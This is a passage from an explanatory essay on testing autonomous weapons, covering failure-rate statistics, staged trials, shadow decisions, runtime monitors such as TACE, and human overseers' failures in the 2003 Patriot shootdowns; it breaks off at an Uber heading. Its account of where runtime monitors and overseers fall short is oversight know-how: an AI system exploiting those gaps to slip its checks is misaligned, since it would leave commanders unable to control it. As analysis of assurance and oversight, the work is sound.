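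Keeping the test pictures secret is not enough, because pictures taken in the same exercise area and the same week as the training pictures would contain the same coincidences. The Department of Defense requires the independent test set to represent real operations and include new kinds of example, and allows it to include faulty or misleading inputs. The Department also suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the place where the weapon will operate. A "trusted agent" helps to maintain the test sets. The programme manager and the test organisations set up this role together, so a reviewer should ask whom the agent answers to.

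### How many clean runs are enough

The simplest calculation is for a trial in which nothing goes wrong. If a weapon fails in a share p of runs, its chance of getting through one run cleanly is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n runs cleanly is (1 − p)^n. This assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the result of another. Testers then look for the failure rate at which n clean runs would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

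p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

This is the 95 per cent upper bound. The true failure rate could be higher, but a weapon with a higher rate would have produced such a clean record less than one time in 20.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Test days at ten runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 3 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 30 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 300 |

A weapon that attacks the wrong target in one run out of 20, on average, has a 21 per cent chance of completing 30 runs without a failure. Thirty such runs therefore do not prove that a weapon is safe, though a minister could easily announce them as proof.

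A rule that allows no failures also often rejects good weapons. If the pass mark is one failure in 100 runs and the trial has 299 runs, a weapon that fails once in 200 runs, half the permitted rate, will fail the trial 78 per cent of the time. Testers can reduce this risk by planning more runs and permitting some failures. They can show the same one-in-100 bound with up to one failure in 473 runs, or up to two in 628. The 628-run plan raises the good weapon's chance of passing from 22 to 39 per cent. Testers have to choose the plan in advance. A team that plans 299 runs, sees a failure at run 250 and then extends the trial to 473 has given the weapon a second chance that the calculation does not include.

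### Comparing the weapon with people

It takes far more runs to show that a weapon is better than soldiers, because the soldiers' error rate is uncertain too. Assume that soldiers attack the wrong target in 2 per cent of runs and that the weapon does so in 1 per cent. Testers want at most a 5 per cent chance of declaring the weapon better when it is no better, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Standard statistical tables turn these two requirements into the numbers 1.645 and 0.842. The number of runs needed on each side is then about

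(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 1,800.

That makes about 3,600 runs in all. If the weapon cut the error rate by a quarter, to 1.5 per cent, the testers would need about 8,500 runs by the weapon and another 8,500 by soldiers. If they knew the human rate exactly, they could show that the weapon halved it with about 1,000 runs of the weapon and none by soldiers. This makes it tempting to take a human error rate from an old study and treat it as exact.

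Soldiers who have run a scenario several times remember where the dummy bus stands, and those who know they are being watched may take more care than they would in a war. Testers can bring in fresh units and rearrange the targets, but this adds to the cost.

### Why similar runs count for less

All these figures assume that the runs are independent, but in most test programmes they aren't. Setting up a scenario with dummies, vehicles and decoys takes time, so testers usually repeat it many times before they move anything. If the weapon recognises a tank under a particular tree on the first run, it will probably recognise it on the next 29.

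Statisticians describe the similarity with a correlation. A value of 0 means two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 means they always give the same result. With m runs in each scenario and a correlation of r, testers divide the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × r. For 300 runs in 10 scenarios of 30, with an assumed correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the runs are worth about 44 independent ones. If all 300 were clean, the upper bound would be about 6.6 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

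The same 300 runs would provide much more information if testers spread them over more scenarios. A hundred scenarios with three runs each would be equivalent to about 214 independent runs, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1.4 per cent. If every repetition of a scenario gave the same result, 300 runs in 10 scenarios would be equivalent to only 10 independent runs, and a failure rate of 26 per cent would remain plausible. When no run fails, the results contain no information about the correlation between runs of the same scenario, so testers have to estimate it from earlier tests that included failures. A test report needs to include the number of different scenarios, which is more important than the number of runs.

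Testing 50 identical drones side by side over one village is close to testing one drone. Sparrow and colleagues point out that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment. Fifty drones with identical software might all mistake the same barn for a bunker, which 50 human gunners would rarely do. In combat, one fault could therefore produce 50 wrong attacks.

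Even a large number of test scenarios covers very little of what a weapon could meet. The simple set of operating limits described earlier allowed 1,440 combinations of conditions. Showing a failure rate below one in 100 in each combination would take 430,560 runs without a failure. The Department of Defense estimates that real systems could easily face billions to trillions of combinations.

### What a software change does to the count

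A clean run is evidence about the version of the software that was running at the time. Suppose a weapon completes 200 clean runs, receives an update, and completes another 99. Its maker is justified in reporting 299 clean runs and a failure rate below 1 per cent only if the update could not have affected anything the runs tested. If the update might have changed how the weapon recognises targets, the safe count is 99, and a failure rate of 3 per cent remains plausible.

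Retraining is especially hard to discount because, according to the Department of Defense, training the same kind of model several times on the same data can produce different models. Even retraining with no new data may therefore give the weapon new faults. Under the department's manual, testers should also consider what happens when engineers compress a model to fit a smaller computer. Test plans must state when and how often developers train the models, including whether they train them during the tests, and how any change in performance relates to earlier results.

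Frequent updates can make a strict pass mark unreachable. If developers release a new version every ten test days and the range has time for ten runs a day, no version will get more than 100 runs. If the pass mark requires more, the force has to freeze the software until the trial is finished, accept a weaker bound, or justify counting results from earlier versions.

One such reason is code isolation, in which developers keep safety-critical software, such as flight control, separate from the rest. Testers can then briefly check a small change to the map display but fully retest any change to the critical software. This works only if the parts are separate, and the guidebook warns that components built as separate modules can still depend on each other in ways that are hard to see.

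Restarting the count after each failure also gives a faulty weapon more chances to pass by luck. Developers will say, often rightly, that they have repaired the fault and that the old failure no longer counts. But if the repairs achieve nothing, a weapon that fails in 1 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 clean runs on each attempt, and about a 40 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. The final report should therefore list every attempt, including those the team abandoned.

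### The calculation for driverless cars

Reliability engineers had long used the formula for clean runs, but driverless cars made it central to the debate about autonomous machines. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no more deadly. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years.

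Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers of autonomous cars could not "drive their way to safety". To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the cars were 20 per cent better than human drivers, their hypothetical test fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take roughly 500 years. Google's test fleet, which had 55 cars at the time, had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015.

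They also thought their figures were optimistic, because they treated the human death rate as known. One year's deaths are only a sample, and the rate keeps changing. It had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, largely because of better vehicle design. Records of less serious harm are incomplete, and one study they cite suggested that 60 per cent of crashes go unreported. Records of the harm soldiers cause are probably worse, since a gunner who hits the wrong house may never find out.

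*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and other groups relied on the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Weapon trials may end with only two or three failures, so testers should use exact methods. The objection does not affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated with the exact formula for clean runs. It matters little for the 11 billion miles, because about 99 people would die over that distance even in the better cars, enough for the normal distribution to be reasonably accurate.

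Weapons are easier to test than cars in one way. Deaths per mile driven are so rare that only an enormous fleet could measure their rate, whereas soldiers may well misidentify one target in every 50 or 100, and a few thousand runs can measure an error rate of that size. But every run of a weapon needs a range, a safety team and targets, while evidence about cars can be collected during ordinary driving.

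### Getting by with fewer live runs

Kalra and Paddock called for other methods to supplement the test driving of driverless cars, and did not conclude that the cars should stay off the roads. They thought pilot studies might be essential before widespread use, because some uncertainty would remain whatever testers did. Weapon testers can also use other kinds of evidence, but each kind replaces some live runs with an assumption.

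Simulation is the most obvious way to reduce the number of live runs. The Department of Defense describes programs that can test autonomous software in trillions of simulated scenarios, faster than real time. It recommends starting with large batches of simulations to find the conditions worth testing, then trying those conditions with real equipment. If the live results differ, engineers should correct the simulation and run the batch again. This assumes that the simulation resembles reality in the respects that matter, and checking that also requires live runs. If 30 live runs all match their simulated versions, the two could still disagree in up to 9.5 per cent of cases, by the same formula as before, and running more simulations would not lower that figure.

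Another reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers in December 2025, had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues. They asked how much test driving adds to the confidence that engineers already have, since nobody would build such a car without taking many precautions first. Bayesian statistics, which the Pentagon's guidebook also recommends, can be used to calculate this. Suppose a weapon is either sound and fails once in 1,000 runs, or has a hidden fault that makes it fail once in 20. If engineers initially put the chance of the hidden fault at 10 per cent, 30 clean runs reduce it to about 2 per cent. If they start at 50 per cent, the same 30 runs reduce it only to 18 per cent. Most of the confidence in the first case comes from the starting figure, so reviewers should ask who chose it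 and on what evidence. The contributor also accepted that it is normally wrong to assume that conditions stay the same.

Testers can also search for failures instead of sampling situations at random. Sparrow and colleagues argue that random sampling will not work for complex autonomous systems, because nobody knows how often each situation will arise in use. For example, a weapon might fail in 0.2 per cent of runs by day and 5 per cent at dusk. If a tenth of the runs take place at dusk, its overall failure rate is 0.7 per cent, which meets a pass mark of 1 per cent, but if four-tenths do, the rate rises to 2.1 per cent and the weapon fails. An enemy who noticed the weakness would attack only at dusk, when the rate is 5 per cent.

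In a search, software varies the light, distance or clutter in a simulation until the weapon's behaviour suddenly changes, and testers then try the conditions around that boundary in real trials. The search depends on how well the simulation represents the weapon and its surroundings. Testers can also arrange runs so that every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. For the 1,440 combinations above, this takes at least 30 runs, because there are six target types to pair with five terrains. These runs will expose a fault that needs only two conditions, such as one target type in one kind of terrain, provided that the fault shows up every time those conditions occur together. They may miss a fault that also needs a third condition, such as fog.

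Testers should keep the results of a search separate from those of the scored runs, because a search does not produce a failure rate. If testers pick the 200 hardest situations they can think of and the weapon fails in 12, it will not necessarily fail 6 per cent of the time in use. A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. Any failure that a search does find still needs a repair or a new operating limit.

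To predict future failures with a performance growth curve, testers plot measures such as wrong decisions or losses of control as developers find and repair faults, then extend the trend. In one common type of curve, the total number of failures grows by the same factor each time the number of runs doubles. If a weapon fails 20 times in its first 200 runs and 10 times in the next 200, the total rises from 20 to 30, a factor of 1.5. The curve then predicts 15 failures in the next 400 runs, a rate of just under 4 per cent. The rate would not fall below 1 per cent until well after 10,000 runs, far later than a manager would expect after seeing it halve from 10 to 5 per cent and assuming it would keep halving every 200 runs.

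Such a forecast assumes that future repairs will be as effective as past ones and that the tests will stay equally hard. The Department of Defense notes that most of these models do not account for changes in the environment. If testers move from a cluttered range to an empty one, the curve will show improvement even if the weapon is no better. Growth curves help testers decide when a weapon is ready for its final trial, but a prediction that it will reach the pass mark cannot replace that trial.

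No feasible number of runs is enough to show that a very serious failure is also very rare. Showing by testing alone that a failure happens less than once in a million runs would take about three million runs without that failure. Sparrow and colleagues point out that armed forces already field explosives based on analysis showing that the chance of a catastrophic failure is typically below one in a million. They propose a similar approach for autonomous systems, called an assurance case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

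An assurance case starts from a main claim, for example that the weapon will not attack anything outside its permitted area. It breaks this down into smaller claims, such as that the weapon always has a correct position reading and that a separate device blocks firing beyond the boundary, until each is specific enough to support with test results, calculations or design documents. It also lists "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and answers them.

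The argument can fail if its parts are less independent than they look. If the navigation system and the blocking device each fail once in 1,000 runs for unrelated reasons, both will fail together about once in a million runs. If both take their position from the same satellite receiver, an enemy who jams it may defeat them at once, and the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies. The Department of Defense acknowledges that it is hard to judge how much overall confidence an assurance case deserves, particularly when it rests on subjective judgements. The people who write an assurance case usually want the weapon approved, so the reviewers should include someone whose job is to find defeaters (reasons the argument could be wrong) that the case leaves out.

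## Running the trial in stages

Testers of an autonomous weapon usually begin with simulation, where mistakes hurt nobody, and gradually make the tests more like combat. The Department of Defense describes a trade-off between completeness and accuracy. Methods that cover very many situations have to simplify them, and realistic tests are too slow and expensive to cover more than a few, so testers need both.

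Between stages there should be a gate, which is a decision to move the weapon on, repeat the stage or send the weapon back. The people running the trial need to write the criteria for each gate before the stage starts, for the same reason that they fix the pass mark first. Programmes divide the work differently and often run two stages at once, but most go through the six stages below in some form. The example used here is an armed drone that hunts tanks inside a marked area.

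### Simulation

In a simulation, the drone's software receives simulated sensor data and steers a simulated drone. The Department of Defense recommends running the weapon's exact software, where practical, on government-owned simulators, so that the evaluation does not depend on the developer's goals. Testers start with one component, such as the camera and the program that finds vehicles in its pictures, and add others until they are testing the whole weapon. They also run the software on the drone's onboard computer, because a decision that takes a tenth of a second in a laboratory may take a second on a smaller processor.

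Simulation is the best place to find faulty logic. Testers can rerun the same situation with only one detail changed, or drive a simulated school bus between the drone and its target. But they cannot use simulation to find faults that involve something it leaves out, such as the glare from a wet road.

A drone that crosses its boundary or ignores a stop order in simulation should go back to the developers. These failures come mostly from the software's logic, and real conditions will only make them harder to avoid. Before a drone with a good score advances, the team should also compare the simulator with real sensor data and list the conditions in which the software did worst, because the live tests will concentrate on those.

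### Mixed live and simulated tests

Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces. A drone may fly over an empty field while its software receives data about simulated tanks and lorries. The Department of Defense advises starting with mostly computer-generated elements and replacing them with real ones as the weapon matures.

Flying a real drone against simulated targets shows how wind, heat and radio delay affect decisions that looked sound in the simulator. The drone may turn more slowly than its model and overshoot the boundary, for example. Operators take part too, so testers can see whether they understand the displays. Simulated tanks are little help in testing recognition because the software receives either their exact positions or images cleaner than those from a real camera.

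In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave broad tactical commands to an uncrewed YFQ-44A combat jet, whose software turned them into real manoeuvres and simulated combat. According to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, the US Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or the combat tasks, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the test was.

If live and simulated results disagree, the team sends the simulator back to its engineers and must reopen any earlier gate decision that relied on it. The drone can advance once the results agree closely, including in the worst conditions on the list.

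### Range trials without live munitions

The drone now uses its own sensors to look for real vehicles and dummies on a closed range, and a recorder logs what it would have hit. This is the first stage to test the whole chain from sensor to decision to movement. In April 2026 the US Air Force let AI agents steer the X-62, a heavily modified F-16, towards other aircraft using live data from an infrared sensor. They carried out 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). Even if none failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be about 10 per cent, and steering towards an aircraft is easier than deciding whether to attack it.

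Range trials rely on stand-ins because few armies own enemy aircraft. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), another report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, points out that human pilots can easily pretend that an American F-35 is hostile, but much AI software cannot. If an autonomous fighter ignores the F-35s that play the enemy, testers do not know whether it failed or correctly recognised friends. The report suggests building the software in separate parts with readable results in between, so that testers can change the label from "F-35" to an enemy type, or from "mannequin" to "person". This tests what the weapon does after identifying something, but testers have to check the identification separately with real examples.

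Testers should treat a wrong selection at this stage as seriously as a wrong attack, even though nothing explodes. The drone advances to the next stage if it meets the pass marks for wrong and missed targets, obeys stop orders, and runs the software version that will later control live munitions.

### Live fire on an empty range

Live munitions introduce recoil, shock, smoke and debris. Firing may knock a camera out of alignment, and the software may mistake a burning wreck for a new target. Testers can also measure how long a shot takes to reach its target and how far fragments fly. But they can afford only a few shots, and an empty range provides almost no evidence of how the weapon would behave near civilians.

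A test described as "live-fire" may involve neither a live warhead nor a real target. In July 2026 the US Air Force announced a live-fire test in which a YFQ-44A launched an AMRAAM air-to-air missile. A spokesperson said the missile was inert and the target digital, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). Such a shot can test the launch and the data link, but not how the aircraft's sensors handle a real target or what a warhead does to it.

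Before the first live shot, the team should clear people from everywhere the weapon could reach if it malfunctioned, not just the area it is supposed to stay in. The drone should move to the next stage only if its live shots land where the team predicted from the unarmed runs and it still behaves correctly after firing. If firing changes how well it recognises targets, it has to repeat the unarmed trials.

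### Exercises with troops

An exercise shows what happens when ordinary soldiers use the weapon. They may enter the wrong search area, forget which mode it is in, or fail to tell the next unit where it is flying. The weapon may also interact with other machines in ways that testing each one alone will not reveal. For example, two drones that each avoid collisions correctly might keep pushing each other off course. Porter and colleagues warn of this emergent behaviour and recommend a regular joint exercise to look for it.

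Exercises against soldiers playing the enemy show whether a unit can use the weapon, but not how it will fare against someone trying to survive, because those soldiers obey safety rules. The weapon moves to the next stage if crews with normal training get results close to those on the range. If they can do this only with help from the manufacturer's engineers, the drone, its screen and the training course are all sent back, and the repair may be to the screen or the course rather than to the drone.

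### Limited supervised use

The last stage is the limited first use in operations described earlier, under restrictions and an overseer. Here a force can learn how often conditions stray outside the operating limits and how the weapon copes with surroundings that nobody arranged, but a few weeks of use will reveal little about rare faults. The force should not use this stage to learn things it could have learned on a range.

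Commanders should relax one restriction at a time, for example allowing longer hours before a larger area. If errors increase after they change both at once, they won't know which change was responsible. After a wrong attack or a failed stop order, the force should suspend use of the weapon in every unit that has the same software.

### Certifying a weapon as hospitals train doctors

For some weapons, a range trial would be too dangerous if it were realistic and would prove too little if it were safe. Porter and colleagues propose a special method for systems that meet four criteria:

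- The system performs several different tasks that need different skills.
- Its failure carries a high risk of real harm to people.
- Simulation would not provide enough assurance.
- The system has not yet shown enough ability in the real world for people to trust it around humans.

One example is a robot meant to replace a neurosurgeon. It would have to diagnose the patient, plan the operation and carry it out. Brains are broadly alike, but their blood vessels and diseases vary, and a small error in a simulator's physics could matter a great deal when millimetres decide the outcome. Hospitals face the same difficulty with residents, junior doctors training as specialists. They let residents do less risky tasks while an experienced doctor watches, ready to step in. In harder cases, the supervisor asks residents what they would do. As residents prove competent, they do the easy tasks with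 less supervision and begin the harder ones under supervision.

Porter and colleagues want to certify military systems in the same way, using a method they call graded autonomy with limited capability fielding. The force chooses the least risky capability that would still be useful, tests it formally and approves the system for that alone. While the system does the approved job, it also makes and records shadow decisions, which it is not allowed to carry out. Tesla has done something partly similar with its driving software.

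For an autonomous fighter that can do several jobs, the steps would be:

1. Testers certify the aircraft for reconnaissance only. On each flight it records when it would have made an electronic attack, such as jamming a radar.
2. Evaluators study these shadow decisions. If they are good enough, the aircraft may make electronic attacks on equipment, but a human must approve each one.
3. If the aircraft does well, supervisors approve less and the shadow decisions move on to a riskier capability.

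In ordinary incremental fielding, a force uses what developers have finished while they build the next part. In a staged trial, the next capability already exists in nearly final form and lacks only approval. The reconnaissance aircraft therefore carries its attack software from the first day, so the shadow decisions come from the software that would later make real ones. But a faulty setting, or a commander in a hurry, could switch on the unapproved attack function. Removing the jammer or leaving the missiles on the ground is safer than relying on a software lock.

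Staged trials give soldiers something useful before testers have proved everything, which Porter and colleagues fear could take decades. A Phalanx gun would probably not need staged trials, because it has one main job that testers can repeat against target drones.

Someone outside the programme should decide which weapons meet the criteria. Porter and colleagues report that when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked programmes to say whether they involved AI, none replied, although the center's own count found several hundred that did.

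The comparison with residents has limits. Unlike a resident, a fighter's software may give no useful explanation of its reasoning. A weak resident harms only his or her own patients, but every copy of the software will make the same mistake. An update can also change how the software makes decisions overnight, which does not happen to a resident's judgement.

### The weak point of shadow decisions

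When an aircraft only records its decisions, the trial cannot show what acting on them would have led to. Suppose the aircraft records that it would jam an air-defence radar. The radar keeps transmitting because the aircraft takes no action. If the aircraft had jammed it, the radar's crew might have changed frequency, moved away or fired at the aircraft. The aircraft makes its later shadow decisions on a flight where it never jammed the radar, so they don't show what it would have decided if it had.

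This matters most when an attack takes several decisions. The drone hunting tanks has to choose a target, pick an approach, check the target again, decide whether to break off, and judge afterwards whether it hit. The shadow record tests only the choice of target. Because the drone never flies the approach, the record can't show whether it would break off if a child stepped out from behind the tank in the last ten seconds. Suppose the drone chooses the target correctly 99 per cent of the time and gets each of the four later decisions right 97 per cent of the time. The shadow record will show errors in 1 per cent of attacks, but about 12 per cent of real attacks would contain at least one (1 − 0.99 × 0.97⁴).

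The record can also make the evidence look larger than it is. If a radar stays in view for ten minutes and the software decides once a second, it may record 600 decisions to jam the same radar. Evaluators should count these as one encounter. The software also has to track simulated ammunition, or an aircraft with two missiles could record 50 launches.

Evaluators then need to find out what was really there. Testers on a range know which vehicles are tanks because they parked them. After a reconnaissance flight, evaluators need another source, such as a different sensor or a patrol that visited the place, because if they look only at the aircraft's own pictures they may make the same mistake as its software. They should also check some of the vehicles the aircraft would have left alone, to find targets it missed.

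Because of these gaps, shadow decisions are better at ruling a weapon out than at clearing it. Evaluators can reject a drone that would have attacked an ambulance, but if it would have attacked a tank, they know only that it chose a suitable target, not how the rest of the attack would have gone. They can simulate the rest from the recorded situation, but they have to assume how the enemy would react. The stage in which a human approves each engagement does produce real consequences, but only for the attacks the human approves.

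### Recording decisions and freezing software

Shadow decisions are useless unless the system records them together with the conditions in which it made them. Porter and colleagues see no feasible way to use field data without such recording. They recommend that nearly every autonomous system have built-in equipment to record, store and send this data, and that buyers include the equipment in the formal requirements from the start.

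The recorder has to save the sensor inputs, the intermediate states and the final decision. Suppose a drone would have attacked a tractor. The sensor inputs may show that dust covered the lens. If the picture was clear, an intermediate state may show that the software labelled the tractor a "tank". If the label was correct, the fault lies in the rules for attacking. The Department of Defense calls this recording cognitive instrumentation, and says it can help testers separate coding errors from weak algorithms, too little training data and faulty sensors. Each of these problems needs a different repair. However, a single large neural network that turns pictures straight into commands has few readable intermediate states, and the department accepts that recording may not explain such a system. The volume of data may also overwhelm analysts.

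Early in testing nobody knows which variables matter, so the recorder may have to save almost all of them. The recordings also need protection, because an enemy who could read them might work out how the weapon makes decisions, and one who could alter them might corrupt its training or test results. The government's own testers may also lack access. Porter and colleagues report that several otherwise understandable systems have already become blackboxes because companies claim to own the software or data. An official should check that the contract gives testers the right to access the software and data.

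Unlike a medical resident, a weapon does not have to learn during its trial. Developers can freeze its decision software so that evaluators can judge how a fixed version responds. If developers change one function, testers have to repeat earlier tests of any approved function that the change might affect, which engineers call regression testing. For instance, a new attack module could slow the navigation that testers approved for reconnaissance. Porter and colleagues also advise issuing learning updates in batches, because drones that learned separately would develop different abilities and weaknesses.

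Good recordings make updates easier to test. Testers can feed the inputs from old flights into the new version and see which of its shadow decisions change. They still need new flights to provide data the developers haven't seen, because the new version may have been tuned to the old recordings.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is separate, simpler software that takes control when the tested system leaves preset bounds. The US Air Force has used one called TACE, from Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that works for the US military. Lutz, D’Amico and colleagues (2018), in *Taming the Terminator*, describe how it works:

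1. Before the flight, the test director sets the limits, such as a boundary or a minimum distance from other aircraft, and the response to each breach.
2. During the flight, TACE's "watchdog" compares data from the aircraft with these limits.
3. If the aircraft breaks a limit, the watchdog cuts off the autonomous software and commands the autopilot directly, for example to circle at a safe point.
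4. The test director decides whether to resume, repeat or abandon the run. An operator can also take over by remote control.

At Edwards Air Force Base in California, engineers ran the watchdog and the autonomous software on separate processors, so that a crash in the software under test would not disable the watchdog. They flew ten increasingly difficult scenarios with small hand-launched drones. In one, two drones searched for a simulated ground vehicle. When one found it, the other flew over and came too close, so the watchdog sent them to different holding points. Other scenarios involved a lost radio link, steep banking and forbidden areas.

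Engineers then moved to a faster aircraft. In July 2019 they flew a jet-powered drone that could reach roughly 250 knots, after an earlier test at 30 knots, according to Casem in *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety*. At 250 knots, a one-second delay carries an aircraft almost 130 metres past its boundary, compared with about 15 metres at 30 knots. In a 2023 trial at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, engineers gave a drone a route that crossed its boundary, and TACE turned it back each time it came close. Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?* reports five flights and 2.7 hours in the air. These flights show that TACE can prevent a planned breach, but they are too few and too short to show that it rarely fails.

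In April 2026, the X-62 team tested improved safety rules that stop autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by the user, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

A person can do the monitor's job when the task leaves enough time. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced in July 2026 that AI had controlled an F-16 in flight with a pilot aboard who could switch the AI off. Air Force testers had first checked that the modified jet itself worked safely, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. Aerospace America reports that the pilot took off, handed control to the AI and took it back to land. DARPA plans to move on to flights with several aircraft at once, which will give a pilot more to watch.

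A monitor works well for limits it can measure, such as position, height and speed. It cannot stop a drone from attacking a bus inside the permitted area unless it can recognise a bus, and software that could do that reliably would no longer be simple. Even measurable limits can be hard to set. A safe height depends on speed, wind and the slope of the ground, and the Department of Defense calls it a significant challenge to define such boundaries and check them in real time. The watchdog in TACE also relies on data from the aircraft, so both could act on a false position reading.

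The department says that a weapon with a validated monitor on board needs less evidence for certification. That is reasonable for the dangers the monitor can detect, provided the fielded weapon also carries the monitor. It does not justify fewer tests of whether the weapon can tell a tank from a lorry. Testers should not score a run as a success if the monitor or an overseer had to intervene to prevent a failure.

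### Task-based certification and experiments

Task-based certification, an approach in the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook, is close to that of Porter and colleagues. Testers certify a weapon for particular tasks in limited operations, rather than passing or failing it as a whole, and add tasks as it improves. They divide each task into smaller ones, test the weapon in realistic scenarios on measures such as accuracy, speed and safety, and withhold certification when they have too little evidence. The drone might be certified to find and report tanks by day but not to attack them.

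The Department of Defense warns that judging complex decisions can be partly subjective. It also allows the standards to evolve with the technology, so it is important to know who can change them. Certifying tasks separately can miss problems that arise when the tasks overlap. A drone may be good at both tracking a tank and avoiding other aircraft, yet lose the tank and start tracking a lorry while avoiding a helicopter. Testers need to test certified tasks together before allowing a weapon to combine them.

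The guidebook distinguishes experiments from certification. Experiments are meant to discover unknown abilities and faults, often before anyone has written firm requirements, and testers may change the success criteria partway through. This is a sensible way to learn about a new weapon, but an official should not accept a "successful experiment" as a passed trial, because a trial needs a pass mark fixed in advance.

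### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme followed several of these stages in 2026. It is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters, including Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A. The Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes a "deliberate, phased test progression". The YFQ-44A first carried inert weapons so that engineers could check how it handled. They then checked in a simulated environment that the data link passed on the operator's commands precisely. The missile shot over the Mojave Desert followed in July.

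*YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the YFQ-42A went through the same stages and fired its missile in November. The target was also digital, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026). In early December, two aircraft of each type flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise, according to *UAV trợ chiến Mỹ tự bay gần 2.900 km* (Báo Mới).

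These tests are weak evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. The Air Force says that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon, which makes the aircraft semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. In the July test, an operator told the aircraft to engage a simulated target, according to Anduril's account in TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. The aircraft then carried out the steps of the attack.

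The Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft before the YFQ-44A began firing missiles, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026). Airforce Technology's *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* reports that General Atomics received its contract in June, five months before its aircraft fired a missile. A production contract does not authorize combat use, and ordering early saves time if the design is sound. But acting on a failed test costs more once a factory is building the aircraft, and the people judging the next test know this. The Air Force's July announcement lists the stages but not the criteria for passing them, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have sent the aircraft back.

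## What overseers can and cannot catch

A runtime monitor can keep a weapon inside its boundary, but the overseer usually has to prevent it from attacking a bus within that boundary. To stop a wrong engagement, an overseer needs a view of the situation, a reason to doubt the machine, time, a working link to the weapon and the authority to stop it. In three closely investigated accidents, people were supervising a machine and still failed to stop it. In two of them, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and in the third, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel.

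### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, as Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the US Army Research Laboratory's study of Patriot accidents.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a missile symbol heading straight for them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's answering equipment had a fault the airmen didn't know about, according to the Ministry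 of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

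Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. No missile could leave until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker and destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot. According to Hawley, the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The human check that the commanders had added depended on one person remembering a setting on someone else's equipment.

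*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the 2003 Iraq war. Two of them hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. Patriot left almost every friendly aircraft alone, but only 82 per cent of its engagements were against enemy missiles, because there were so many more friendly flights than missiles.

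### The Uber test car

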